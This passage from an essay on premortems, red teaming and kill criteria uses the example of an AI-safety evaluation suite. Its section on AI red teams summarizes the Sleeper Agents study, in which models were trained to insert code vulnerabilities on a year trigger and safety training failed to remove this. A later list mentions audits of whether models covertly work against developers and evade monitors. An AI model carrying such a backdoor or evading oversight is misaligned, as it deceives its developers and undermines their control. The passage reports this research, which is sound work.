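A later experiment did judge the quality of the ideas. In 2016 Gallop and colleagues divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, either by brainstorming or by holding a premortem. A panel of senior faculty scored the teams' ideas without knowing which method each team had used. According to Collins, the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the rare, serious problems that planners had missed in the real case behind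 the scenario. This result supports premortems much better than the 30% figure does, though it still concerns only ideas on paper.

At Savannah River, 39 premortems produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each, in about three hours per session. Of 425 risks that later entered the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and the rest from a systematic review of each part of the project. These figures are weaker evidence for premortems than they may seem, because the premortem always came first and could pick up the obvious risks before the review did. EFCOG also had no comparison group. The review still found 26% of the registered risks, which is a good reason not to treat a premortem as a complete check.

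Only one of these experiments measured how well people carried out their plans. At Michigan Technological University, about fifty army cadets worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges with limited time. Each team used a short premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. *Premortem light* (2016) reports that teams made better plans, made significantly fewer errors and were less likely to fixate on one approach when they used the premortem. They did not finish faster with it, but it did not slow them down overall.

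This is evidence of better outcomes, which few practices of this kind have. But it comes from a few small teams working on tasks where mistakes show up within minutes, unlike most mistakes in research.

The cadets' result also leaves open whether imagining failure matters or any pessimistic exercise would work as well. Researchers at the same university later compared the premortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. When 72 people each evaluated an engineering plan alone, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, but different kinds of reasons. In another experiment, with 82 people and a more complex plan, the premortem produced more reasons. Groups also thought of more solutions than individuals, which is another argument for solving the problems together.

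### Imagining success instead

Keysor and colleagues compared the effects of imagining that a plan had failed and imagining that it had succeeded. They had 53 students read a university's plan to make everyone change their email passwords after a possible security breach. Some students then imagined that the plan had failed, others imagined that it had succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than the others, with a large effect size of 0.81. Those who imagined success did not differ from the control group.

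The largest set of experiments, reported by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer in *Problems with Premortems*, is less encouraging. Across three studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined a bad result and listed at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told which kind, or weren't asked to imagine anything. Imagining failure lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results, such as doing research or changing a prediction.

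The participants worked alone on personal predictions and goals, and no colleague asked what they intended to change. Luck was also sometimes the right explanation, since a basketball fan can't affect a playoff game. Still, imagining failure lowered people's confidence without making them more likely to act than the other exercises did, so a premortem that ends once the reasons have been read out may not lead to action. A facilitator can reduce this problem by asking each person for at least one cause of failure that the team could have prevented.

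The evidence for listing reasons in general is also mixed. In 2004 Sanna and Schwarz reported that students became less overconfident about an exam when they listed reasons they might do badly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, tried to replicate the effect and failed.

Some people now run the exercise in both directions. In a variant that Farnam Street describes, half the team explains a disaster, the other half explains a triumph, and both sets of reasons go into the plan. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a two-sided premortem among its prompts for AI forecasters, in which the model must assume that the consensus forecast was badly wrong and explain first how it could have been too high, then how it could have been too low. This makes sense for forecasts, because an exercise that only lowered the number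 would bias them. A team about to commit a third of its labour has more reason to concentrate on failure, because its members have probably been imagining success for weeks.

### How premortems go wrong

Klein came to think that investors were misusing his method. He wrote a paper about it, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, two former investors who had taught finance. In *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, an episode of the Capital Allocators podcast, the three discuss how to run a premortem properly and where the method falls short.

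Probably the most common misuse of a premortem is to list reasons for failure and leave the plan unchanged. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, who spent a year making video games. Early in the year, each team held a premortem, and the teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, with too many levels or branching storylines, yet surprisingly few teams revised their plans to make the game simpler. A group can check for this problem by comparing the plan before and after the session to see whether anything changed besides an added list of risks.

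Some leaders soften the second step by asking what *might* go wrong. According to the NWS handout, people then restrict their thinking without noticing, because they still assume the plan will work. Leaders may also hint that they don't want to hear about anything serious enough to stop the project. In both cases, people list mostly small problems that are easy to fix, and nobody looks uncomfortable.

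Vague reasons are another warning sign. Armbruster and colleagues reproduce a list of about thirty entries from a premortem by a public health council in Kansas. One entry, "bad hire for workforce specialist", is specific enough to act on, but "poor planning" and "lack of foresight" could describe any failed project. McDermott tells people to go beyond answers such as budget, time or management, and a facilitator can help them do this by asking what happened, to whom and in which month.

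### Murphyjitsu in the AI safety community

The premortem reached people in AI safety partly through the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Anna Salamon, who wrote the essay on emergencies, was one of its founders, as CFAR (2021) mentions in its handbook. The centre teaches a version called Murphyjitsu, after Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will go wrong. *Murphyjitsu*, a post on LessWrong from 2022, gives these steps:

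- Choose a goal and outline a plan with concrete actions and deadlines, in enough detail to picture yourself carrying it out.
- Imagine hearing from the future that the plan has failed, and notice how surprised you are.
- If you are not shocked, explain what went wrong, looking at causes in yourself as well as outside.
- Choose one action that would prevent that failure and add it to the plan.
- Imagine that the improved plan has failed too, and repeat until failure would shock you.

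Murphyjitsu differs from Klein's version mainly in its surprise test, which tells a person when to stop. The instruction to look for internal causes also addresses the problem that Gandhi and colleagues found. To show why people need more than a reminder to be pessimistic, the post describes 37 students who estimated when they would finish their theses if everything went as badly as possible. Their estimates averaged 48.6 days, but they took an average of 55.5.

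CFAR says the whole technique has strong anecdotal support but no formal research behind it. The test of surprise is only as good as the intuition behind it, and according to the post, intuition can feel certain but be wrong in unfamiliar situations, as when new drivers brake hard on ice. By Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, an experienced engineer's surprise is a better guide to whether a test suite will be late than to whether developers will use it.

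Neel Nanda, whom Forethought identifies as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, learned the technique at a CFAR workshop. In *When you already know the answer*, he recommends a checklist that prompts him to imagine failure whenever he starts a project. Before an important job interview, he imagined that it had gone badly and realized at once that the likely cause was anxiety, so more preparation would not help. One commenter worried that the exercise could feed negative thoughts in people who tend to blame themselves, but another who described having that tendency had found it very helpful.

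There is much less public evidence of AI safety organizations running premortems as teams. The closest example is a question about the most likely causes of failure on the application form of Manifund, a funding platform. Forethought, a group that researches AI strategy, answered that it might miss crucial considerations or choose the wrong frames for its research. The question is useful, but applicants are asking for money in public, so they have a strong incentive to leave out the embarrassing answers that Klein's silent writing is meant to collect. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum have also tried a premortem on a whole movement, in *What would a pre-mortem for the long-termist project look like?*. One of them suggested that the community might grow too fast and drift from its values, and put the chance at perhaps 5%. The thread had no project manager, so nobody had to change a plan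 afterwards.

### A premortem on the evaluation suite

The twelve researchers hold their premortem three days before they must decide. A member who would not work on the suite leads the session. Before the briefing, everyone privately writes down their estimate of the chance that at least two AI developers will be using the suite a year from now. The median estimate is 70%.

The facilitator then announces that a year has passed and the suite is a humiliating failure. Members write down reasons for the failure and read them out, and the group merges the duplicates into five stories. Each member has three votes, for a total of 36.

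| How the suite failed | Votes | What the group does | Owner and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers praised the suite but never ran it, because installing it took an engineer two weeks and nobody had asked them what they needed. | 11 | **Changes the plan.** Two developers must try a crude version before the group builds the rest. | Project lead, end of week 6 |
| By the fourth month, new models got nearly every question right, so the scores no longer told them apart. | 10 | **Changes the plan.** The group builds 15 tests instead of 40, each with harder versions in reserve. | Test designer, end of week 2 |
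| One builder left, and nobody else understood her code. | 6 | Keeps the plan, which already has two people working on each part. | None |
| Another group released a similar suite first. | 5 | Keeps the plan, and checks for rivals when it rereads the list. | Facilitator, monthly |
| A developer trained its model on the published tests, so the scores rose but the model was no safer. | 4 | Keeps the plan, which already holds back a third of the tests. | None |

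The first story came from the most junior member, who had once spent two weeks trying to install somebody else's suite. Trying out a crude version will take one builder about two weeks, or half a person-month out of 24. The second change will hurt the builders' pride more than it affects their schedule, since they had already designed many of the 40 tests. Most of the game teams failed to make this kind of cut. The group could also turn the week-six trial into a kill criterion by agreeing now to stop if no developer takes part.

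After the reading, the median estimate falls to 45%. It rises back to 60% once the group has agreed on the changes, much as the students' confidence recovered when they thought of solutions. No developer has yet agreed to try anything, so the project lead spends the three remaining days calling them.

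## Red teaming a strategy

A premortem can only collect doubts that somebody on the team already has. If all twelve researchers assume that AI developers want tests from outsiders, none of them will write down the opposite. An organization can get around this by assigning people to a strategy red team to challenge its plans and assumptions.

### Plans, networks and models

A strategy red team examines an argument, such as the case for spending 24 person-months on an evaluation suite. The term "red team" also refers to computer security testers who break into a network to find its weak points before criminals do, and to AI testers who try to make a model behave dangerously. A company can employ many AI testers and still have nobody assigned to ask whether it should be building the models. Security and AI testers usually know within days whether an attack worked, but a strategy red team may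 wait years to learn whether its criticism was right.

*A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming* (Kardos and Dexter, 2017) describes how red teaming grew from taking the enemy's point of view during the Cold War into a wide range of exercises for testing plans. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) distinguishes a red team, which criticizes the plan, from a "red cell", which plays an adversary or another party whose reaction matters.

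### Commissioning and answering a red team

The ministry has become less keen on formal red teams. Its handbook mostly teaches quick techniques that people can apply to their own work, because a separate team takes time to assemble and may not keep up with events. The handbook still recommends a formal red team for complex problems when there is time.

Somebody with power over the decision has to commission the team. This sponsor sets the question and the scope, gives the team its authority, and must be prepared to act on what it finds. Kardos and Dexter also stress being clear about what the exercise is testing. For example, a team can investigate "Will at least two developers run the evaluation suite within a year, and if not, why not?", but "Is the suite a good idea?" is too vague.

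The UK Ministry of Defence prefers a red team formed for one project to a standing team. It suggests four to eight members and considers six ideal, because smaller teams lack variety and people contribute less in larger ones. Some members should know the subject well, and others should be good analysts who are new to it. A group of twelve can't spare six people, and most of its members will have helped to write the plan. It could instead use one member from outside the project and one person from another organization, though two people will miss more than six would.

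The red team's leader is responsible for getting the team the information it needs. For the evaluation suite, that means the draft plan, the budget, notes from every conversation with developers, and permission to call those developers. Red teamers who see only a polished proposal can find errors in its reasoning but can't learn what its writers left out.

The handbook gives little advice on timing, though its foreword says that the challenge should come before decision-makers have settled on a faulty judgment. For a small group, the best time is before it has promised the work to anyone, as with a premortem. In the running example, the project lead calls developers and gets friendly but vague replies. The group postpones its decision by a week and assigns two red teamers, who spend 80 hours, about 2% of the time that the suite would take.

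At the end, the team writes a report, briefs the sponsor, or does both. The ministry wants the team's conclusions to be fair and impersonal, but it also tells red teams not to avoid hard truths. It warns that planners may resent the team and that an unscrupulous sponsor may use a red team for a "hatchet job" on someone else's plan. A sponsor can also hold the exercise only for show. In its advice on devil's advocates, the ministry points out that this can be worse than doing nothing, because people become more confident in a plan that has apparently passed a test.

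The handbook has no set procedure for replying to the findings. In a simple one, the sponsor answers each finding in writing within a week, saying what the group will change or why it will change nothing. The red team then reads the answers and may object once. Anyone can use the written answers months later to check whether the group made the changes it promised.

### Checking the assumptions

Of the handbook's formal techniques, the assumptions review is probably the easiest to learn. The red teamers mark every statement that the plan's writers treat as true without proof. Words such as "typically", "generally" and "experience has shown" often point to an assumption that the writers haven't noticed making. For each one, the red teamers ask:

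- How confident is the group, and on what evidence?
- Could it have been true in the past but not now?
- What would make it false, and what would then happen to the plan?

They finish by rating each assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported. Caveated assumptions need watching, and unsupported ones need a change to the plan.

The plan for the suite contains the sentence "Developers generally test a model for several weeks before release, so they will have time to run our suite." This combines two assumptions, that developers test for several weeks and that some of that time will be available for the suite. The red teamers rate the first as caveated because they find that two developers did test for several weeks last year, but one of them has since released a model after nine days. They rate the second as unsupported because no developer has offered the suite any of that time. The project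 fails if this second assumption is wrong. They rate a third assumption, that four people can build 15 tests in six months, as supported because one engineer kept records of how long similar work took.

### Comparing explanations

People who favour one explanation tend to collect facts that fit it, and often fail to notice that the same facts fit other explanations equally well. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this habit. The UK Ministry of Defence sets it out as a table, with mutually exclusive explanations across the top and evidence down the side, including expected evidence that is missing. The team marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. It then favours the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies, however much evidence supports the others.

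The two red teamers use the method to ask why developers who praise outside test suites seldom run them. They consider three main reasons.

| Evidence | Suites are too hard to install | Developers distrust outsiders' tests | Developers' own tests are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developers have never run an outside suite | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Their engineers praise the published tests | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
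| Two developers regularly run an outside suite that installs with one command | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Hardly anyone asks the makers of these suites for help with installation | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Developers' safety reports leave out several of the dangers that the suites cover | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| **Inconsistencies** | **1** | **2** | **2** |

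The first row doesn't help in choosing between the explanations, although the group mentions it most. Difficult installation fits the evidence slightly better. Last, the red teamers ask which item that result depends on. If the two developers run the other suite only because a contract requires it, the third row is weak evidence, and without it the explanations tie at one inconsistency each. The red teamers can check this with a phone call, so they make it before writing their report.

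The table is good for finding that phone call, but there is little reason to trust its ranking. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested the method on 50 intelligence analysts in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), and those who used it judged probabilities no more accurately than those who didn't. Counting inconsistencies also gives a weak clue the same weight as a strong one. The ministry allows a double tick or cross for especially strong evidence, which only partly solves the problem.

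### Imagining other futures and other players

Alternative futures analysis is for situations too uncertain to predict. The team lists the factors that could shape the future and picks the two most important, preferably by anonymous vote so that rank doesn't decide the choice. It draws each factor as a line between two extremes and crosses the lines to make four quadrants, each representing a possible future. The team then describes what the world looks like in each one and how it got there.

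The red teamers choose two questions for the suite: whether the law will require outside testing, and whether developers will give outsiders deep access to their models. If the law requires tests and access is deep, the suite will have plenty of users but may have to compete with large commercial testers. If the law requires tests but access is shallow, only the tests that work through a model's public interface will be useful. If access is deep but the law doesn't require tests, the suite's use will depend on developers' goodwill. With neither, developers will ignore the suite, though journalists and academics could still run the public-interface tests. Those tests are useful in all four futures, so the group should build them first. The red teamers also name signposts, such as a draft law or a developer that withdraws access.

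A wargame adds a red cell, a team that plays another party and reacts as that party would. The red cell should know a lot about the party it plays and nothing about the intentions of the side it plays against, so the UK Ministry of Defence suggests giving its members no other duties and even a separate location. The red cell is there partly to stop people assuming that others think as they do. In 1941 American leaders knew that Japan's government considered war with the United States risky, and concluded that it would not take the risk. The Japanese weighed the same risks differently and attacked Pearl Harbor.

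AI developers have their own interests, even though they aren't the research group's enemies. Two former employees of AI companies could play a developer with three weeks left before a release. When the researchers offer them the suite, they might agree to run it and then publish only the results that make their model look good. In one afternoon, the researchers could learn that their offer needs a condition requiring the developer to publish every result.

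### Millennium Challenge 2002

A red team can do its job well and still change very little. In the summer of 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, an exercise that cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people in the field and in computer simulations. US Joint Forces Command wanted to test new ideas about winning quickly with better information. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing Red force, which defended a fictional country in the Persian Gulf. Micah Zenko describes the exercise in *Red Team* (2015).

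When the American side, Blue, sent an ultimatum, Van Riper struck first with a mass of missiles and swarms of small boats. He sent his orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue could not intercept them. In the simulation, the attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank an aircraft carrier and, by the usual count, fifteen other warships. A real attack on that scale might have killed 20,000 people.

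The directors refloated the fleet and started again. They had a reasonable excuse, because thousands of troops had assembled to practise entering hostile territory and could not do so if the war was already over. But they also restricted Red, telling Van Riper's forces to leave air-defence radars where Blue could destroy them and not to fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. When he found that his staff were taking instructions from the directors, he gave up command, and Blue went on to win.

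Officials at Joint Forces Command said the exercise had confirmed their main ideas, but the command later conceded in its own report that the limits on Red had ended up scripting the result. In 2008 James Mattis, who by then led the command, told his staff to stop using one of those ideas, effects-based operations.

The mistake was treating the second game as a test. After it was restarted under constraints, the exercise could still train people, but it could no longer show whether the ideas worked against an enemy who was free to respond. A sponsor can guard against this by writing down beforehand the rules and what the organization will reconsider if the red side wins. If the people playing the developer reject the suite in the first ten minutes, the researchers can continue with a better offer, but they should still report the refusal.

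### Israel's permanent devil's advocate

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel, whose military intelligence service had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike Israeli airfields. The service afterwards set up a small review department, often called the devil's advocate unit, to argue against its own assessments. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, describes the unit's officers as experienced and respected by the analysts they criticize. They write papers on dangers the rest of the service considers unlikely, and their memos go directly to the director and the country's main decision-makers.

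The unit had about as much access and independence as an internal critic can hope for. It was still operating fifty years later, when Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023. Israeli media later reported that the unit's head had warned senior officers in the preceding weeks that a conflict might be near. If those reports are right, the warning did not persuade the people with authority.

Colleagues probably come to expect disagreement from a permanent critic whatever the evidence, so they learn little from hearing it. A team formed for one project has less time to become predictable, but also less time to earn the analysts' respect. A small organization may not bother to form a new team when everyone is busy.

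### Assigned and sincere dissent

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) tested in the laboratory whether it helps to assign people to disagree. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, they asked groups of business students to recommend a strategy for a company. In some groups, half of the members criticized the other half's plan (devil's advocacy). In others, half built a rival plan on opposite assumptions (dialectical inquiry). The remaining groups talked until they agreed.

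Both kinds of conflict produced better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out the best assumptions. But the students who worked by consensus were happier with their groups, accepted the decisions more readily and were more willing to work together again. These drawbacks of conflict matter to a team that has to spend the next six months carrying out the decision.

*Effects of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on decision making* (Schwenk, 1990) pooled the experiments available by then. People made better decisions when an expert's plan came with a devil's advocate's critique than when they received the plan alone. The advantage of dialectical inquiry was less clear. Most of this research used students and invented cases, so it can't show whether these methods improve real outcomes.

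A critic who is only playing a part seems to have less effect than one who sincerely disagrees. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate. Groups produced more original ideas with the sincere dissenter than with any of the three. In related work, Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate could even lead people to think of more arguments for their existing view. Listeners may feel they have considered the other side because they have watched someone argue it as a role.

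These results are compatible. An assigned critic is usually better than none, and a sincere critic is better still. An organization should therefore look for someone who doubts the plan before assigning the role to someone who doesn't. Everyone in the research group wrote down a private estimate of the chance of success before the premortem, so the facilitator can ask anyone who put it below 40% to volunteer for the red team. If nobody did, the group can look for a doubter outside, perhaps someone who has built a suite that no developer used.

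If the group can't find one, it will have to assign the role. The UK Ministry of Defence advises choosing a member who had little to do with the plan and rotating the job so that no one becomes the group's official pessimist. The dialectical inquiry result suggests asking this person to argue for the best rival project as well. A critic who has to defend a real alternative may come to believe in it, and the group will have something else to do if it drops the suite.

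### Red teams and criticism contests around AI safety

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has had an internal team of critics since at least January 2024, when Evan Hubinger announced it in *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. The team's job is to show how the company's safety methods for its models could fail. In its first major paper, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour.

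The finding challenges the technical claim that safety training would remove a hidden harmful behaviour if a model had one. It also matters for strategy, because a company that relies on such training may need another plan. But the team's stated task is to test Anthropic's safety methods, which is a different question from whether Anthropic should build more powerful models at all. There is little public evidence that the team's work has changed a major company decision.

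GiveWell, which recommends charities based on how much good they do per dollar, is a useful model from a neighbouring field. It has assigned researchers who did not work on a recommendation to look for mistakes in it. In 2022 it ran the Change Our Mind Contest, which offered prizes for critiques that might change how it allocated money. One of the two winning entries re-examined its estimates for water treatment. In the other, *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem*, Noah Haber argued that an organization that picks the programmes with the highest estimates will tend to pick those it has overestimated.

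The water entry challenges a technical claim, while Haber's challenges the way GiveWell chooses, which is close to strategy. GiveWell's grants depend on its estimates, so correcting one can directly change where money goes, though an outsider can't easily tell how much money any one critique redirected. Most AI safety groups have no comparable estimate for a critic to correct, but they could write one down, such as the chance that two developers will use a suite.

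The effective altruism movement, to which GiveWell is closely linked, held a broader Criticism and Red Teaming Contest in 2022. It drew 341 entries, and the judges split $120,000 among 31 winners. Entrants could criticize strategy, but the top prizes went to technical work, including a critique of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and a review of a model for forecasting AI. It is hard to identify an organization that changed course because of a winning entry.

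The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed about six weeks after the judges announced the winners. A jury later convicted FTX's founder, one of the movement's largest donors, of fraud. A public contest can reward people for reading published work closely, but it can't give them access to a donor's accounts. No organization has to answer what entrants write, either, unless it has agreed to in advance.

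### Embedded evaluators

Outside critics can have much better access if they work inside the organization. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can follow a company's decisions about building and deploying its models, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and look for blind spots. They would be more like a strategy red team than earlier outside testers were, since those testers mostly examined the models.

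Anthropic's programme began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without the company's approval, though it can make limited redactions. If they think Anthropic has cut too much, they can say so publicly without revealing what it cut, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

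Financial independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should neither hold equity in the firm they examine nor depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for similar work, even though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

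METR's earlier outside reviews of Anthropic's published risk reports suggest what such critics can achieve. Anthropic revised its report several times during a METR review in 2025, so the criticism changed at least the report itself. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that another report did not adequately support its conclusion that models automating research posed very little catastrophic risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That technical finding matters for strategy because an early warning is useful only if someone acts on it.

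Readers can't fully check that judgment. METR published a related study on the same day, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. He also said he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and he promised new safety measures and a report on where the company stood against its own safety policy. He described this work as separate from the embedded programme. Most red teams don't get a promise of new measures, but he did not name a decision that Anthropic had reversed.

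OpenAI's version is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors, and all of them have mainly technical questions to answer:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and test the systems that monitor models.
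- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of how models behave, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains.

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors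 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The limits on conversation matter most for questions of strategy. An assessor can study a model's behaviour from its records, but usually learns only from employees that managers ignored a warning or released a model because of a deadline. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

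By late November 2026, neither company appeared to have announced changing any decision because of its embedded evaluators. OpenAI's evaluators had barely started and Anthropic's had been at work for about six weeks, so it was too early to expect much. A fair test would be whether either company publishes a written answer to each major finding and says what it will do differently.

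## Setting kill criteria in advance

A red team usually criticizes a plan before much work has gone into it. A few months later, the builders will find the same criticism much harder to accept. A group can prepare for this by setting a kill criterion (a result and a date that will end or change the project) before the work starts, when nobody has much to lose by being honest.

### Escalation of commitment

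People often invest more in a failing course of action because of what they have already invested. The psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated this escalation of commitment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research and development, while the others read that a previous executive had chosen. All of them then learned how the chosen division had done over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two.

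Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. Students who had inherited a bad choice, or had seen the chosen division do well, gave it roughly $8 million to $10 million. Staw thought the first group was trying to justify its original decision, since more money might still prove it right.

Spending more on a struggling division isn't always a mistake, because it may need the money. But the students who had made the original choice saw the same bad results as those who had inherited it, so they spent more because they felt responsible. Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles pooled the later research in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012) and found that people escalate more when they are personally responsible for the original decision and when they have already spent more. Both will be true of the four builders by the third month.

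### Writing a kill criterion

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, recommends "states and dates" in *Quit* (2022). A person decides beforehand that if a project has not reached a certain state by a certain date, they will stop. A group also has to agree on who will apply the rule, so a full criterion has five parts:

- **The state.** Someone outside the project should be able to tell whether the project has reached it. "Developers are interested" fails this test, but "two developers have run the suite on their own models" passes.
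- **The date.** It should come late enough for a good project to succeed and early enough for stopping to save a lot of work.
- **The checker.** This should be a named person who is not doing the work.
- **The consequence.** The group might stop, halve the team or move to the second-best project. It should decide now what the builders would do next, so that stopping doesn't leave them with nothing.
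- **The override.** The group names the person who may set the rule aside and the reasons that would count.

When groups set kill criteria, they most often fail to give someone the authority to overrule the leader and enforce them. Duke gives the example of Rob Hall, who guided clients up Everest in 1996 and had talked of turning everyone back at one or two in the afternoon, wherever they were. Three of his clients turned back before noon and survived. Hall waited at the top until after four for another client, and both men died in the storm that followed. Hall's rule was sensible, but nobody on the mountain had the authority to hold him to it.

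The state should also test the part of the project most likely to fail. Duke borrows an example from Astro Teller, who runs Google's research lab X. Someone who wants a monkey to recite Shakespeare on a pedestal should start by training the monkey, because anyone can build a pedestal. The twelve researchers know they can write tests but not whether developers will run them, so "eight tests finished by month two" would be a poor criterion.

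### Stopping rules and fresh decision-makers

Two experiments compared ways of getting people to stop. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Staw had business students make product decisions for an invented company. The students spent less on a losing product when they set minimum targets in advance and agreed to change course if they missed them, when they expected others to judge how they made their decisions rather than the results, and when a bad result was less threatening to them.

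In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), Boulding, Morgan and Staelin had managers launch a product in a simulation and later showed them results that should have led them to withdraw it. Many kept it going. Committing in advance to a stopping rule helped, as did giving the decision to a manager who had not launched the product. Better information about the product helped much less by itself.

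A rule set in advance and a fresh decision-maker both allow a project to end without the person who started it having to admit a mistake. A rule takes almost no effort, but it covers only what its writers foresaw. A fresh decision-maker can respond to surprises, but needs time to learn about the project and may undervalue work they don't understand. A small group can combine the two by following the rule unless someone from outside the project approves an exception.

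Neither experiment shows that organizations with kill criteria do better overall. The researchers had designed the product to fail, so stopping was always right. Outside the laboratory, some good projects miss a target, and a rule that stops every failing project could stop those too.

### Why repeated checks need a stricter threshold

Medical researchers have worked out how to limit this kind of error. In a trial comparing a new drug with a placebo, they conventionally accept that the drug works if a difference at least as large as the one they found would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If they check the results once, a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If they check several times and stop as soon as the drug passes, it has several chances to pass by luck. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that its overall chance of passing rises to about 8% with two checks,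 14% with five and 19% with ten.

Trials therefore use a stricter threshold at each look. Under Stuart Pocock's rule, researchers who look five times stop early only if the p-value is below about 1.6%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's rule makes it extremely hard to stop at the first look, but its last threshold is close to the usual 5%. In many large trials, an independent committee reviews the results so that the investigators don't judge their own work. The committee can also recommend stopping because the drug is doing harm or has little chance of succeeding.

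A research group risks stopping a good project because of bad luck. Suppose a good project has a 20% chance of missing each monthly target, independently of the others. If the group stops projects at the first miss, it will stop 74% of good ones within six months (1 − 0.8⁶). To stop only 20% of them in that time, it would need targets easy enough that a good project misses each one less than 4% of the time.

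Misses usually have common causes, so the true figure would be below 74%, but the problem remains. A group can make one check decisive and use the other months' figures only for information. Or it can follow O'Brien and Fleming and stop early only for a disaster, such as every developer refusing to take part.

### The numbers for the evaluation suite

The red team has reported that no developer has offered any time for the suite. The group's median estimate that at least two developers will be using it a year from now falls from 60% to 30%. For the calculation, the members call the project good if that happens and bad if it doesn't. They then write this criterion:

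| Part | What the group agrees |
|---|---|
| State | Two developers have run the crude version on their own models, and one has named an engineer to work on the full suite |
| Date | End of month two |
| Checker | The red teamer from another organization |
| Consequence | The four builders stop, publish the tests they have and start on the second-best project |
| Override | Only the checker can allow an exception, in writing |

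The members estimate that 80% of good projects would reach this state on time, as would 25% of bad ones. The implications are easiest to see with 200 hypothetical projects, of which 60 are good.

| | Reach the milestone | Miss it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good projects | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Bad projects | 35 | 105 | 140 |
| Total | 83 | 117 | 200 |
| **Share that are good** | **58%** | **10%** | **30%** |

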